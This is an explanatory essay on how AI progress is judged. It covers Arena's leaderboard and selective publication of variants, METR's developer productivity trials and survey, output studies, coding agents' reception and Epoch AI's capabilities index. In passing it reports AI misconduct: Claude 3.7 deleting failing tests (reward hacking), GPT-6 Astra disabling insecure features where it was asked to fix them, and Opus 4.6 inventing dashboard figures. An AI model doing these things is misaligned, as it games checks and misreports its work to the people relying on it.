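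Every's preference for Fable on complicated apps also has some support. According to the Latent Space round-up, Fable 5.1 scored 70 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, and Astra scored 67. On the firm's general index, Astra matched GPT-5.6 Sol and scored five points below Fable 5.1. On a research benchmark run by the search company Perplexity, however, Astra scored 13.5% higher than Fable 5.1 and cost slightly less per task. A verdict that starts with the kind of work, as Parrott's does, is more useful than a single overall verdict, which hides these differences.

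The reviews also have a selection problem. Latent Space disclosed that it was doing similar work with Fable and other models, but wrote about Astra because OpenAI had offered the most generous trial limits. A laboratory can thus affect which model people read about in launch week without influencing reviewers' conclusions. Early access for prominent reviewers also annoyed paying customers, who could not yet use the model to check the reviewers' claims.

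### Arena and the best of 27 variants

Some of these problems disappear when many people judge models without knowing which ones they are judging. This is the idea behind Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that a Google DeepMind employee called by its older name, LMSys. A user types any request, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for each opponent's strength. If one model scores d points higher than another, its expected share of wins between them is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate, and a 10-point lead to about 51%.

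Hiding the models' names removes brand loyalty, and users keep supplying new requests, so a model can't memorise the questions in advance. But people usually vote for the answer they liked after one reading. Few will run a long program or check a legal argument before choosing, so tone and layout can still win votes.

Another problem was that Arena let companies test unreleased versions privately and publish only the score of the version they chose, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to Arena about its own treatment.

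Publishing only the best of many variants' scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good, just as publishing the best of repeated benchmark runs does. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. With 27 independent variants, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.977^27, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be 2.0 standard errors too high.

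The number of points a developer can gain by testing several variants and picking the best depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model to Arena twice under different names and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points too high. Arena replied with a simulation in which testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes added only about 11 points. That implies a standard error of about 5 points, which would give a gain of about 10 points for 27 variants. Even a gain of 10 points can affect a ranking, since four other models scored between the two identical Cohere entries.

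Arena correctly pointed out that those two scores were within each other's margins of error, which is also why publishing only the higher one would mislead. Arena has a stronger objection to a simulation by Singh and colleagues that showed much larger gains, of 50 to 100 points. It argues in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. If one variant is better, finding it is a legitimate use of a test. In Singh and colleagues' second experiment, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that difference may well have been real.

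The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes come in. If a score pools 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 fresh ones, about 60% of the original error remains, and further votes keep reducing it. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena promised to label its score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes do not help if a company has tuned its model to what voters like. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on varying amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a model as its judge, so the gain with human voters might be different.

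### A trial in which users misjudged their own speed

Arena measures preference, which is a matter of opinion, but users can be factually wrong about whether a model saves them time. The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), which reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025.

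Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

The programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts also wrongly predicted that AI would save time, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

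The participants did each task only once, which helps explain their error. They knew how long it took with AI but had to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Anyone who says that a model saves them ten hours a week faces the same difficulty.

The slowdown applies to a particular setting and to tools that are now far out of date. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew them thoroughly. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people on the same work. Their more lasting finding is that a group of experts could be wrong about whether AI tools sped up or slowed down their own work, even after months of using them.

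### Why the follow-up could not settle the matter

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it published results from more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Negative numbers mean that AI saved time.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
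| Returning programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. By then many programmers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic users stayed out of the study. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

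An experiment could greatly understate the time AI saves if programmers don't submit the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on half of a programmer's work and 50% on the other half. If the programmer submits only tasks from the first half, the experiment will find a saving of 5%, although the average across all the work is 27.5%.

It was harder to tell in which direction other problems biased the estimate. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, and then could not say how long the first task had taken. METR believes that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

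TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the published data and found a time saving of 6% overall. The saving was 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference larger, and did not report how uncertain the figures were. Still, this suggests that programmers may have some idea of where AI helps them most, even if they misjudge by how much. TFD also estimated a saving of roughly 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and programmers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the biggest gainers in the data. TFD deliberately leaned towards a high figure, and the missing cases could be more extreme than anything in the sample.

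### What users report about their gains

Because these experiments were so difficult, METR (2026) turned to a survey of 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

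Counting the time AI saves can exaggerate its benefit, because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI they wouldn't have built the dashboard at all, because it hardly matters to the project.

The respondents also thought their gains were growing. They put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. They gave all three figures at the same time, so the trend depends on memory and expectation. They recalled a 30% gain for early 2025, whereas the only randomised trial for that period found that participants lost time, though it studied different people working on unusually demanding projects.

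METR gives several reasons for caution. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

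Records of what people did can replace their memory of it, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without the model. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions from January 2026 to estimate that the staff had finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without it. METR treats this as an upper limit on the real gain, because people use an agent where it helps most and the rest of their work goes no faster.

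### What happened to output

Two studies from 2026 counted what programmers produced instead of relying on self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

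Developers reached the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. A later analysis compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose use had not changed. By this method, AI use accounted for a rise to about 1.46 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once, and could be due to AI, pressure from the target or something else. Heavy users gained most and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more.

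The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though the target gave people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. However, each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewers may therefore have missed faults that take longer to appear.

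The study also covers the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Reviewers had called the last two a large advance, but developers who used AI did not gain detectably more than other developers after any of the three releases. This is weak evidence against the reviewers' view, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after Opus 4.6, too few for a precise comparison. The method also can't detect a benefit that reached everyone in the same month.

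In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that gains followed the timing of major model launches. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

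| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each step towards something a customer can use. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the steps that still need people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. For example, if writing code takes 40% of the time spent on a release and AI makes it five times faster, the total time falls by 32%, which allows about 47% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the increase would be only 67%.

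The number of new apps also rose in three of the four marketplaces the study examined, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or customers had not yet found them. The study covers mostly public projects and leaves out the software that companies write for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

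These figures may explain why users are enthusiastic even though the amount of software released has risen only modestly. A developer whose commits have nearly tripled could honestly report working three times as fast, as METR's median respondent did, while releasing only 30% more software. The two studies covered different people, so the match may be a coincidence. If it is not, METR's respondents may have described one stage of their work accurately but overestimated its effect on the rest.

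### Which judgements deserve weight

People can judge a piece of work in front of them better than they can estimate how long it would have taken by other means. An editor can tell whether a draft is fit to publish, and a programmer can tell whether a bug is real. Their verdicts deserve weight, especially if they apply the same standard to the same kind of work with each new model. A claim to be twice as productive with a model deserves much less weight, even from an expert, unless a record of output supports it.

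Counting helps because users tend to remember the striking cases. Jozefiak pays attention to how many corrections a model needs before its output is good enough to use. This is a better measure than a feeling of speed, and a user can write the number down and compare it across models. The comparison still needs dozens of tasks, which the user should choose before seeing how the models do.

A user's report that a new model is no better than the old one is informative mainly if the old model often failed at that user's tasks. In that case, the report is evidence that the new model's improvements did not extend to that kind of work.

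What people give up to use a model is also evidence of how much they value it. The programmers who turned down $50 an hour because they didn't want to work without AI plainly valued it, and they had more at stake than a survey respondent. But they may have valued it for sparing them effort as much as for saving time, so their refusal doesn't measure how much it raised their productivity. Arena votes have the same limitation. Enough fresh votes are good evidence of which answers people prefer, and someone choosing a model for conversation needs little else. For long, difficult work, the judgement of a few specialists who have checked the results should carry more weight.

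## How coding agents changed the sense of progress

In the winter of 2025–26, several experienced programmers changed their minds about AI within weeks. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, said in October 2025 that agents "just don't work". In November he still wrote about 80% of his code himself. By December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, agents were writing 80% of it. In a February post that Willison reproduced, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

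The best published score on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, showed no such abrupt change, rising by less than four points between September 2025 and February 2026.

### From answers to whole tasks

A programmer using a chatbot describes a problem, copies the suggested code into the project and runs it. If the code fails, the programmer pastes the error message into the chat. An agent does these steps itself. It searches the project for the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and its tests, reads the errors and tries again until it has a change to submit.

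In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes one such job from June 2026. Willison wanted the tools in the program Datasette Agent to be able to pause midway and ask the user for approval. Fable 5 first used workarounds, because the underlying software library did not support pausing. When Willison told it that it could change the library too, it replaced the workarounds with proper features and wrote tests and documentation for them. Willison spent several hours on what felt like several days' work. The main session used 78 million tokens, worth $99 at list price.

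Agents also take steps nobody asked for. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that during a bug hunt, Willison came back after a few minutes to find Fable 5 opening browser windows. It had written its own web pages to reproduce the bug and worked out how to take screenshots of them.

People who use agents now judge whether the finished work is what they wanted and how closely they had to supervise it, instead of judging each answer. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the coding models succeeded at most of the daily tasks that engineers at SemiAnalysis gave them, and that the engineers complained mostly about style, design and speed. In one comparison, the engineers asked Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for a new dashboard and supplied an existing one as an example. Opus 4.6 copied the example's home page, which GPT-5.5 left out, so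 someone who only glanced at the two dashboards would probably have preferred Opus 4.6's. But many of Opus 4.6's figures were invented, and GPT-5.5's data were much more accurate.

Tests from the chatbot era covered almost none of the skills a coding agent needs, such as noticing that its code has failed or keeping track of a job for an hour. MMLU, a standard benchmark from 2020, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions, and most questions in Humanity's Last Exam require one short answer that a program can check. A model can become much better at agent skills without answering any more of these questions correctly. SWE-bench did test agents, but mostly on clearly described tasks that take a person under an hour. A small gain in reliability per step barely changes scores on short tasks, but it can double the length of job that an agent completes.

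### Scores and reception, release by release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, and Nathan Lambert reviewed them within days in his AI newsletter, Interconnects. *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025) describes a minor improvement over Claude 3.7 on the benchmarks Anthropic chose to publish, and lower scores on some popular coding tests. Anthropic got its most impressive figures by generating several answers and having an internal model pick the best, which customers could not do.

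The large improvement was in a test of reward hacking, or satisfying the grader through a shortcut instead of doing the work. Claude 3.7 had annoyed programmers by often taking shortcuts like deleting tests that its code failed. A model that does this less is much more useful to anyone who leaves an agent to work on a project unsupervised. Lambert expected people who write a lot of code to notice a major improvement, but did not plan to use Claude much himself. A month later, he had come to agree with Anthropic's approach and predicted more releases with small benchmark gains and large practical ones.

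METR's maintainer study found the opposite for these models. More tests passed, but hardly any more of the work was acceptable. The agents worked unsupervised, so the study could not measure whether Opus 4 was easier to work alongside. Still, Lambert's claim of a large practical gain rests on impressions, and the best controlled evidence does not support it.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed on 18 November 2025. It made a very large gain on Humanity's Last Exam, and commentators announced that Google was back in the lead. By February, Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026) judged that Gemini had "effectively no impact at the frontier of coding agents". Kan and colleagues offer a reason for the high score, which is that Google budgeted at least $100 million in 2025 to buy science and mathematics questions like the exam's from data companies. Neither the benchmarks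 nor the early praise predicted how little programmers would use the model.

Claude Opus 4.5, released six days after Gemini 3 Pro, is the model most closely associated with the change of opinion that winter, but it did not stand out on general benchmarks. The table lists each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model ability, beside Lambert's view of the model as a coding agent. The scores come from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

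| Model | Released | ECI | Lambert's view in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153 | Almost no impact |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 152 | A step change when used in Claude Code |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 157 | Regularly failed simple version-control tasks in Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 156 | Another step in the right direction, and the easiest to use |

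Opus 4.5 has the lowest score of the four, partly because the index covers much more than programming. On one mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI lists, Opus 4.5 scored 34% and GPT-5.2 scored 74%, a difference that matters little to someone building a web application.

Users, however, described a change in how they worked. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, uninstalled his code editor after realising he had not needed it for weeks. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives one of Karpathy's examples, a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a description in plain English. Karpathy said it would have taken a weekend three months earlier. Willison notes that the public code contributions of Tobias Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, were sparse until November and rose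 sharply from December to February. But Karpathy also warned, according to The Decoder, that agents made subtle conceptual mistakes, like "sloppy junior developers".

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that the OpenAI model had markedly higher coding scores than earlier models from either company. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reported that Opus 4.6 took first place on Artificial Analysis's general index. After using both models for several days, Lambert thought GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly better at finding and fixing bugs and had improved more on its predecessor than Opus 4.6 had, but needed more detailed instructions. When he asked it to tidy up a set of changes and submit them, it might skip files or put things in odd places, whereas he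 could trust Claude to understand what he meant. He recommended Claude to people with little programming experience.

Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, did well both on benchmarks and in practitioners' judgment. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that it scored 29.3% on FrontierCode and 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, far above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic said that the model's lead grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Karpathy called it an advance "of the same order" as the one in November, and Lambert (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, called it the next major step in AI capabilities.

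Other scores that Mowshowitz collected rose much less. On AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 15.5%. On a version of GDPval that compares models in pairs, Fable 5 had a 56% win rate against Opus 4.8. Anyone who looked only at these two tests would have expected a routine update.

### Whether release-day scores still tell users much

Lambert argued in February 2026 that higher benchmark scores no longer meant a noticeably better model. He said that from about 2023 to 2025, laboratories were building the basic functions of language models, such as reasoning at length and using tools. A higher score then meant a chatbot that was clearly more reliable and could do more. By 2026, in his view, the leading models had those functions and differed in how well they handled long, loosely described tasks. He barely looked at the scores for Opus 4.6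 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and the ones he saw would not have convinced him that either was much better. He recommended constantly using several models, and expected that for months or years people could track progress only through consistent testing and clear reporting.

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 fit this argument well, but several other releases do not. GPT-5.3-Codex was announced as better at programming, and Lambert himself found it slightly better, though the scores did not reflect how much supervision it needed. Opus 4.7 improved on many benchmarks in April 2026, but not dramatically, and Kan and colleagues found it a small improvement in use. Fable 5 led on nearly every test, and most reviewers thought it was the best model available.

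It is fairer to say that scores are poor at ranking close rivals, especially when the tests are unlike the user's work. A large lead on several tests of agents doing realistic programming is still informative. FrontierCode would have predicted Fable 5's reception better than the office tests. But this is hindsight, and a handful of releases can't establish it. A proper test would record on release day what the scores predicted, then compare that with what people were using three months later.

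### Why the change seemed sudden

Steady progress can look sudden when an agent's work is useful only if it finishes the job. Karpathy explained the change in roughly this way in January 2026. According to erdscribe's *Karpathy on Claude Code*, he wrote that agents, especially Claude and Codex, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December.

Claude's attempts to finish Pokémon Red show how such a threshold works. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) recounts that Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in a single building. Opus 4.6 needed only about 30,000 steps to get from the start of the game to Victory Road, a cave near the end. It was stuck there for months because it did not recognise the floor switches that it had to push boulders onto. Opus 4.7 recognised them and won in May 2026. The account describes a huge improvement from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and no big leap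 in intelligence from 4.6 to 4.7, but someone who looked only at whether Claude had finished the game would have seen no progress with 4.6 and a breakthrough with 4.7.

Better harnesses could also have caused the difference, and they certainly affect what users think of a model. In the spring of 2026, many people accused Anthropic of deliberately making Opus 4.6 worse before releasing its successor. Anthropic denied it, but then found three bugs that had affected nearly all users of Claude Code. Users had noticed a real decline and blamed the model for faults in the software around it.

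The timing is a problem for this explanation, however, because Claude Code was already Lambert's favourite agent in May 2025, half a year before most of the excitement. Lütke also used a different harness, Pi, for at least one of his projects. Cherny said that when he asked Fable 5 to debug something, it took measurements and confirmed the fix before declaring success, though nothing in Claude Code's instructions told it to. Cherny works for Anthropic, but he also knows those instructions well.

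Another possible explanation is that the users changed. Delegating is a skill, and people trust an agent with larger jobs only after it has done smaller ones well. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, quotes Karpathy as saying that he could not remember when he had last corrected the agent, so he trusted it more and more. When Every tested Fable 5, Every's most skilled AI users found the model "paradigm-shifting" for their hardest tasks, while less skilled users struggled to find a use for it. Another user, who was used to restricting agents tightly, found that Fable 5 did better with fewer restrictions.

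Karpathy, Cherny and Lütke all changed how they worked at around the same time, which suggests a shared cause, and new models are the obvious candidate. If the main cause were learning to use agents, people who started at different times should have changed their minds at different times. The evidence is weak, because prominent programmers read each other's posts and many people have time to try new tools over the winter holidays.

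The US government unintentionally provided a better test in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release. Users went back to Opus 4.8 with the same harness and skills, and many told Mowshowitz how much they missed the newer model. This suggests the model itself made a difference, though novelty could explain some of the enthusiasm after only three days. A count of the jobs people finished before, during and after those three days would be much stronger evidence.

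Willison describes a similar case from October 2026, in which a team let agents develop a game with very little supervision. The team said that Fable 5 had made this possible and that Opus 5.5 was not quite good enough. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, Astra switched off the insecure features instead of fixing them. But the team had developed its workflow while using Fable, so the other models may have been at a disadvantage.

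An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the same programmers Opus 4.5 and an older model, each in an old and a new version of the harness. If the harness were responsible, the older model would do nearly as well as Opus 4.5 in the new harness. If learning were responsible, experienced users would keep most of their gains when they went back to the older model, and beginners would gain little from the newer one. If a threshold were responsible, a longer series of releases would show the chance of completing each step rising gradually, but the share of long jobs that needed no correction rising suddenly.

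The available evidence suggests that the change required improved models and that harnesses and practice made it larger, but the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

### Heavy users who noticed little

Some people who use agents all day did not share the excitement. Matt Parlmer gave Fable 5 hard software engineering problems for a full working day and found it incrementally more capable but significantly harder to steer. Hasan Can ranked it below both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 for agentic coding and accused Anthropic of tuning it to benchmarks. Mowshowitz, who collected these reports, thinks Can is badly mistaken. The economist Mike Konczal saw no notable improvement for parents who build apps as a hobby, although Fable 5 did help with his technical work.

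How large an advance feels also depends on which model the user had before. Miles Brundage found Fable 5 very good but less of an advance than Anthropic's staff had led him to expect. He suspected that they rarely used other companies' models, and had never really used Opus 4.8 at its highest setting because they already had the stronger Mythos. Frequent releases also make progress feel more gradual. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 between February and early June 2026, so someone who switched each time experienced several small improvements, while someone who returned after half a year got them all at once.

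The enthusiasts may also have given too much weight to striking results. The programmer Taelin called Fable 5 "my personal singularity moment" after asking it to speed up an experimental program. In two hours it made one test run 1,770% faster and four others at least 100% faster. The average gain was 22%, presumably across the remaining tests. Opus 4.8 had made most tests 6% to 34% faster, so the two models were about equally good in ordinary cases. Fable 5 also found a subtle bug that Taelin thought might otherwise have gone unnoticed, but Taelin had not finished checking whether its main optimisation was correct.

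Closer examination of an agent's work can lower one's opinion of it considerably. A researcher at METR (2026) re-examined an agent's project based on the card game Slay the Spire, months after first scoring it, and found moderate problems that only close inspection or an experienced player would reveal. The researcher's general impression is that models' work looks worse the longer one examines it, while people's work gives a more accurate first impression. If so, reviews from launch week will tend to be too favourable, and a user who has to maintain the code may become less impressed over time.

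A project as a whole can speed up less than its coding does. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a 1.6 times speedup in engineering within AI development, but only a 1.15 to 1.2 times speedup in overall AI progress. Engineering is only part of the labour involved, and progress also depends on computing power for experiments. A researcher who judges agents by how soon results arrive could reasonably find progress slow, even while delegating most of the coding.

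### How Valentine's indicators turned out

In March 2025, when Valentine's security company was seeing little benefit from new models, Valentine proposed judging future progress by how well models handled long tasks like those an employer might assign, by Valentine's own experience in the code editor Cursor, and by tests such as Claude playing Pokémon.

Long tasks have shown the clearest progress. According to Anthropic's own announcement, its customer Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 had completed a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. In a test by the company Thoughtful, Fable 5 worked without human help for 17 hours to train a weaker model to solve a puzzle. The weaker model's success rate averaged 34%, compared with under 4% for those trained by other frontier models. Redwood Research considers METR's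 older benchmark of long tasks mostly saturated.

Valentine's own experience seems to have changed too. A reader of the original post later asked whether things were different since Opus 4.5. Someone who appears to be Valentine replied "Completely different" and described the software vulnerabilities that the company was finding with the latest Codex models as "crazy". This fits the threshold explanation, since a series of earlier models had made little difference on the same task.

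Pokémon was a less useful indicator than Valentine had hoped. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at Pokémon Red in early 2025, even with an overlay that helped it make sense of the screen. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had completed a remake of the game using only screenshots. That is a large improvement, but it appeared later in Pokémon than in programming. Opus 4.5 was stuck for weeks at a time during the same winter that programmers were handing over most of their work to coding agents, so anyone who relied on Pokémon would have missed the change until the following May.

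One reason is that the game tests whether a model can make out small, coarse images, which programmers rarely need to do. The developer also changed the harness for Opus 4.7, adding tools to zoom in and save screenshots and letting the model press more buttons per step, so the step counts are not strictly comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had won a version of the game a year earlier with much more help from its harness. All the models had also read walkthroughs, although these did not give them the solutions to individual puzzles.

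Valentine's bet, that the first model to saturate Humanity's Last Exam would still be unemployable as a software engineer, remains undecided. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2, with tools, in November 2026, but nobody knows how high a perfect model would score. Kan and colleagues cite a study in which 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers contradicted published research, so the exam may be closer to saturation than the score suggests. "Unemployable" is also hard to define. Latent Space's reviewers already considered GPT-6 Astra a fully capable AI engineer, while Fable 5.2 led FrontierCode with less than half of its changes good enough to merge.

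Valentine was right that the exam was a poor guide to engineering ability. Gemini 3 Pro made a very large gain on it but barely changed how programmers worked. However, models became useful engineers before they mastered the exam, contrary to what the bet implied. Karpathy was delegating 80% of his coding long before any model came close to saturating it.

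## How many test results are combined into one measure of progress

Humanity's Last Exam can separate models released since early 2025, but it can't show how much they have improved on GPT-3, which would have got almost nothing right. The older benchmark MMLU shows that earlier progress but can't separate the newest models well. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, little better than the 25% a model would get by guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and laboratories have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

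Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, and their scores can't simply be combined into one continuous measure. The percentages don't show whether the rise from 44% to 86% on MMLU was a larger advance than the rise from 13% to 74% on Humanity's Last Exam. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2 and Claude 3.7, which are too far apart in ability to compare meaningfully using separate benchmarks.

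Epoch AI and METR have each built a scale for comparing AI models across generations. Epoch AI statistically combines many existing benchmarks, and METR rates tasks by how long they take a person.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works somewhat like a chess rating. A chess player gains more from beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and a model gains more from a good score on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. Epoch AI takes the mathematics from item response theory, which statisticians developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

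1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score changes as ability moves away from that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
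|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates two models of similar ability more sharply, but it saturates sooner. WeirdML stays informative over a much wider range.

Models tested on both old and new benchmarks make it possible to compare older and newer models that never took the same test. Suppose that all slopes are 0.1, and that on an easy benchmark an old model scores 50% and a middle model scores 90%. The formula puts the middle model ln(0.9/0.1)/0.1, or 22 points, above the old one. On a hard benchmark, the middle model scores 20% and a new model scores 70%. That puts the middle model 14 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty and the new model 8 points above it, so the new model is 22 points ahead of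 the middle one and 44 ahead of the old one.

The comparison depends heavily on the middle model's scores. If it had scored 98% on the easy benchmark, it would be 39 points above the old model, and if it had scored 99%, 46 points above, a difference that one faulty question could cause. Epoch AI limits this problem by linking models through 41 benchmarks and including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Its statistical model also gives less weight to extreme scores. A score of 99% measures a model's ability about five times less precisely than a score of 50%.

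The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of a point, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a few days later.

The 24-point gap between Fable 5.2, at 174, and GPT-5, at 150, predicts how much their benchmark scores will differ. On a benchmark where GPT-5 scores 50%, Fable 5.2 should score about 87% if the slope is 0.08 and about 99% if it is 0.21. Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra predicts a difference of about 10 percentage points on a benchmark where the slope is 0.08 and Astra scores 50%. The scores do not show that Fable 5.2 is 16% more able than GPT-5, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

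In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, a 14-point gain triples a model's odds of success. At 14 points a year, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 equals about four months of progress. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend, but one release is not enough to show that the trend has changed.

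### What the index leaves out

Epoch AI publishes each score with a 90% interval, which reflects how noisy the benchmarks are and how many the model was tested on. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI fixed their scores. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. New results can change a score long after a model's release, since Epoch AI estimates all model abilities and benchmark difficulties together.

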